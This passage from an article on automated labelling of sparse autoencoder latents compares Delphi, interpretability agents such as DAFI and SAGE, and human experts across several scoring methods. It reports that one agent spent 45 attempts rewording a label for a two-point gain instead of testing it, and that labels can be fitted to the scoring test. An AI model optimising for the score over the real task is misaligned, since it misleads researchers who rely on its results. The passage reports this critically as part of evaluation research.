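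After that, changes to the explainer brought smaller gains. GPT-4o reached a purity of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o mini, and 50 snippets gave 0.71, compared with 0.67 for five. The gains may have shrunk because the latents had become the limit, or equally because an explainer can learn only so much from strongly activating text, however much it reads.

### When the latent's role is in the output

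Parkhamchuk and Payne faulted Delphi's labels for seven of their 50 latents because the labels described the inputs, while the latents are about the next token. Latent 11, for example, predicts a next token related to applications. Delphi's label described the text before that token and scored 85.5% on detection, so it was probably a decent account of when the latent activates. The error was to present this as the latent's role. A pipeline that doesn't use the tokens a latent promotes can hardly avoid this error.

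In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues tested labels on both the inputs and the outputs of features. Combinations of input-based and output-based descriptions did better than either kind alone. In tests by Puri and colleagues, labels based on promoted tokens scored higher on faithfulness than labels from the improved prompt (0.29 versus 0.21) but lower on clarity (0.38 versus 0.57).

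In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a description of what activates a latent differs from a description of what the latent promotes. They built an agent called DAFI that writes a label of each kind. For 215 latents in Gemma 2 2B, both labels passed their tests.

| Relation between the two labels | Share | What activates the latent | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
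| Same concept | 29% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 64% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7% | "Progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The 71% includes input labels that are not mistaken. "Tourism" describes its latent's inputs correctly, and a reader could guess from it that the latent might promote holiday destinations, but nobody would guess British spellings from "progress". The error rate depends on how far the output can differ from the label before the label misleads someone. The smaller audit's share, 14%, falls between the two extremes.

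### An agent, the standard pipeline and human experts

If explainers cause most failures, giving them the means to run experiments should produce better labels. If the latents are at fault, it should make little difference. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this with an agent that could write texts to confirm or refute a label, sample weaker activations and amplify the latent to observe the effect. They compared its labels with Delphi's and with labels by human experts, who used Neuronpedia's tools:

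| Labels for 27 latents | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

They take this as weak evidence that the quality of the latents limits the scores. Some of the detailed results support this interpretation. The agent's and Delphi's scores correlated at 0.81, so the same latents tended to be difficult for both. The best labels averaged 91.6% for latents with at least half of their activation on a single token, but only 76.7% for the most diffuse latents.

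But the human experts scored 16 points below Delphi. A limit set by the latents can't explain that gap, because it would cap everyone at roughly the same score. Either the experts' labels were worse, or the scorer couldn't use them properly.

The scorer is the more likely cause. Almost all of the experts' shortfall against Delphi came from detection and fuzzing, in which a language model has to apply the label. The experts' labels nearly matched Delphi's on the embedding score, which only compares vectors. For latent 1, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. For latent 7, a human label about grammatical words in nonstandard uses did well in manual tests but scored 30.5%. An uninformative label would score about 50%, so the scorer seems to have applied this one backwards.

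This doesn't prove the human labels were better, because the experts wrote them to meet the audit's own criteria and no independent judge compared them with Delphi's. Human descriptions can also be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a part of Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token. In 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

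The agent also had faults. It lost track of earlier findings during long runs, and on latent 7 it made 45 attempts at rewording a label to gain two percentage points instead of testing the label further. It rarely used its tool for amplifying latents, because describing their effect on the output more accurately didn't raise the score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result scored higher than both the agent and Delphi, which suggests that scores can rise without a better understanding of the latent.

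Haklay and colleagues also found that an agent and a one-pass explainer did about equally well at describing the parts of a network involved in particular tasks. The agent ran an average of 14 experiments on each part, but the evaluation only compared the final descriptions with published ones, so the agent got no direct credit for testing its descriptions.

### Agents that wrote better labels

Other agents have clearly beaten one-pass labels. In *SAGE*, GPT-5 fills every role in the agent and also wrote the Neuronpedia labels used for comparison. The experiment covered ten latents from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over the 12 layers, generative accuracy was 0.30 for the Neuronpedia labels and 0.59 for SAGE's. This is the share of texts that reached at least half of the latent's highest activation in the original snippets. Predictive accuracy, a simulation score on new snippets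 from across the activation range, rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

The experiments helped the agent correct the label for one latent in Qwen3 4B, for example. The Neuronpedia label covered English contractions with "n't", but the agent found that "won't" and "don't" didn't activate the latent, so it narrowed the label to "can't". This is the "don't stop" problem again, which the agent could solve because it could look for counterexamples.

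Generative accuracy is somewhat biased towards *SAGE*, as it was towards the trained explainer, because both develop their labels using the same kind of test as this measure. The gain in predictive accuracy is smaller, but that measure is more independent of how the labels were developed.

Liu and colleagues use a harder test, which combines two measures. *A* is the share of texts written to fit the label that activate the latent. *B* is the share of closely related texts, written to fall just outside the label, that leave it inactive. The input score is

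2AB ÷ (A + B)

A label that is too broad lowers *A*, and one that is too narrow can lower *B*. On 100 latents, DAFI scored 91.4% and the agent from *SAGE* scored 78.3%. DAFI's first attempts scored 82.1%, so its revisions added about nine points. But DAFI receives this score as feedback during revision, so part of the gain may come from fitting the labels to the test.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent revises a label up to four times and then ranks the candidates on seven measures. A revised label came first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These results are weaker than they look, because when four of the five candidates are revisions, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, a revised label came first for 64% of features,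 so the original label won more often than chance would predict.

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026), by Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, focuses on latents that are hard to interpret. Repeated experiments improved prediction accuracy by 7.7% over existing methods. One latent that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to activate on tokens that express parallel ideas. The researchers argue that many supposedly uninterpretable features may just need more than one attempt to label.

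The choice of test may explain why Parkhamchuk and Payne saw no such benefit. Experiments are most useful for finding where a label is too broad, and detection scores barely drop for that error when the non-activating text is ordinary. Their agent also ran on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than GPT-5. Agents' better scores on tests with near misses therefore suggest that explainers cause a good share of the failures, even if the agents' own tests exaggerate the improvement.

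Experiments have been less successful at establishing how latents affect a model's output than at establishing what activates them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks. The agents nearly matched a human expert at finding latents whose activations distinguish concepts, but did far worse than the expert at using latents to steer the model.

DAFI also gives a reason to doubt that nearly half of all latents are noise. Its input and output labels both passed for 215 of 250 latents, or 86%. An input label passed if at least 80% of the texts written to fit it activated the latent and at least 80% of the near misses did not. A latent with no pattern would be unlikely to meet that standard. The comparison with DECODE is rough, because DAFI's latents come from a smaller model, and a fifth of them come from its first layer, where simple word detectors are common.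 A label can also pass by describing a latent's clearest trigger, even if it explains none of the weaker activations that made the snippets look incoherent to DECODE's experts.
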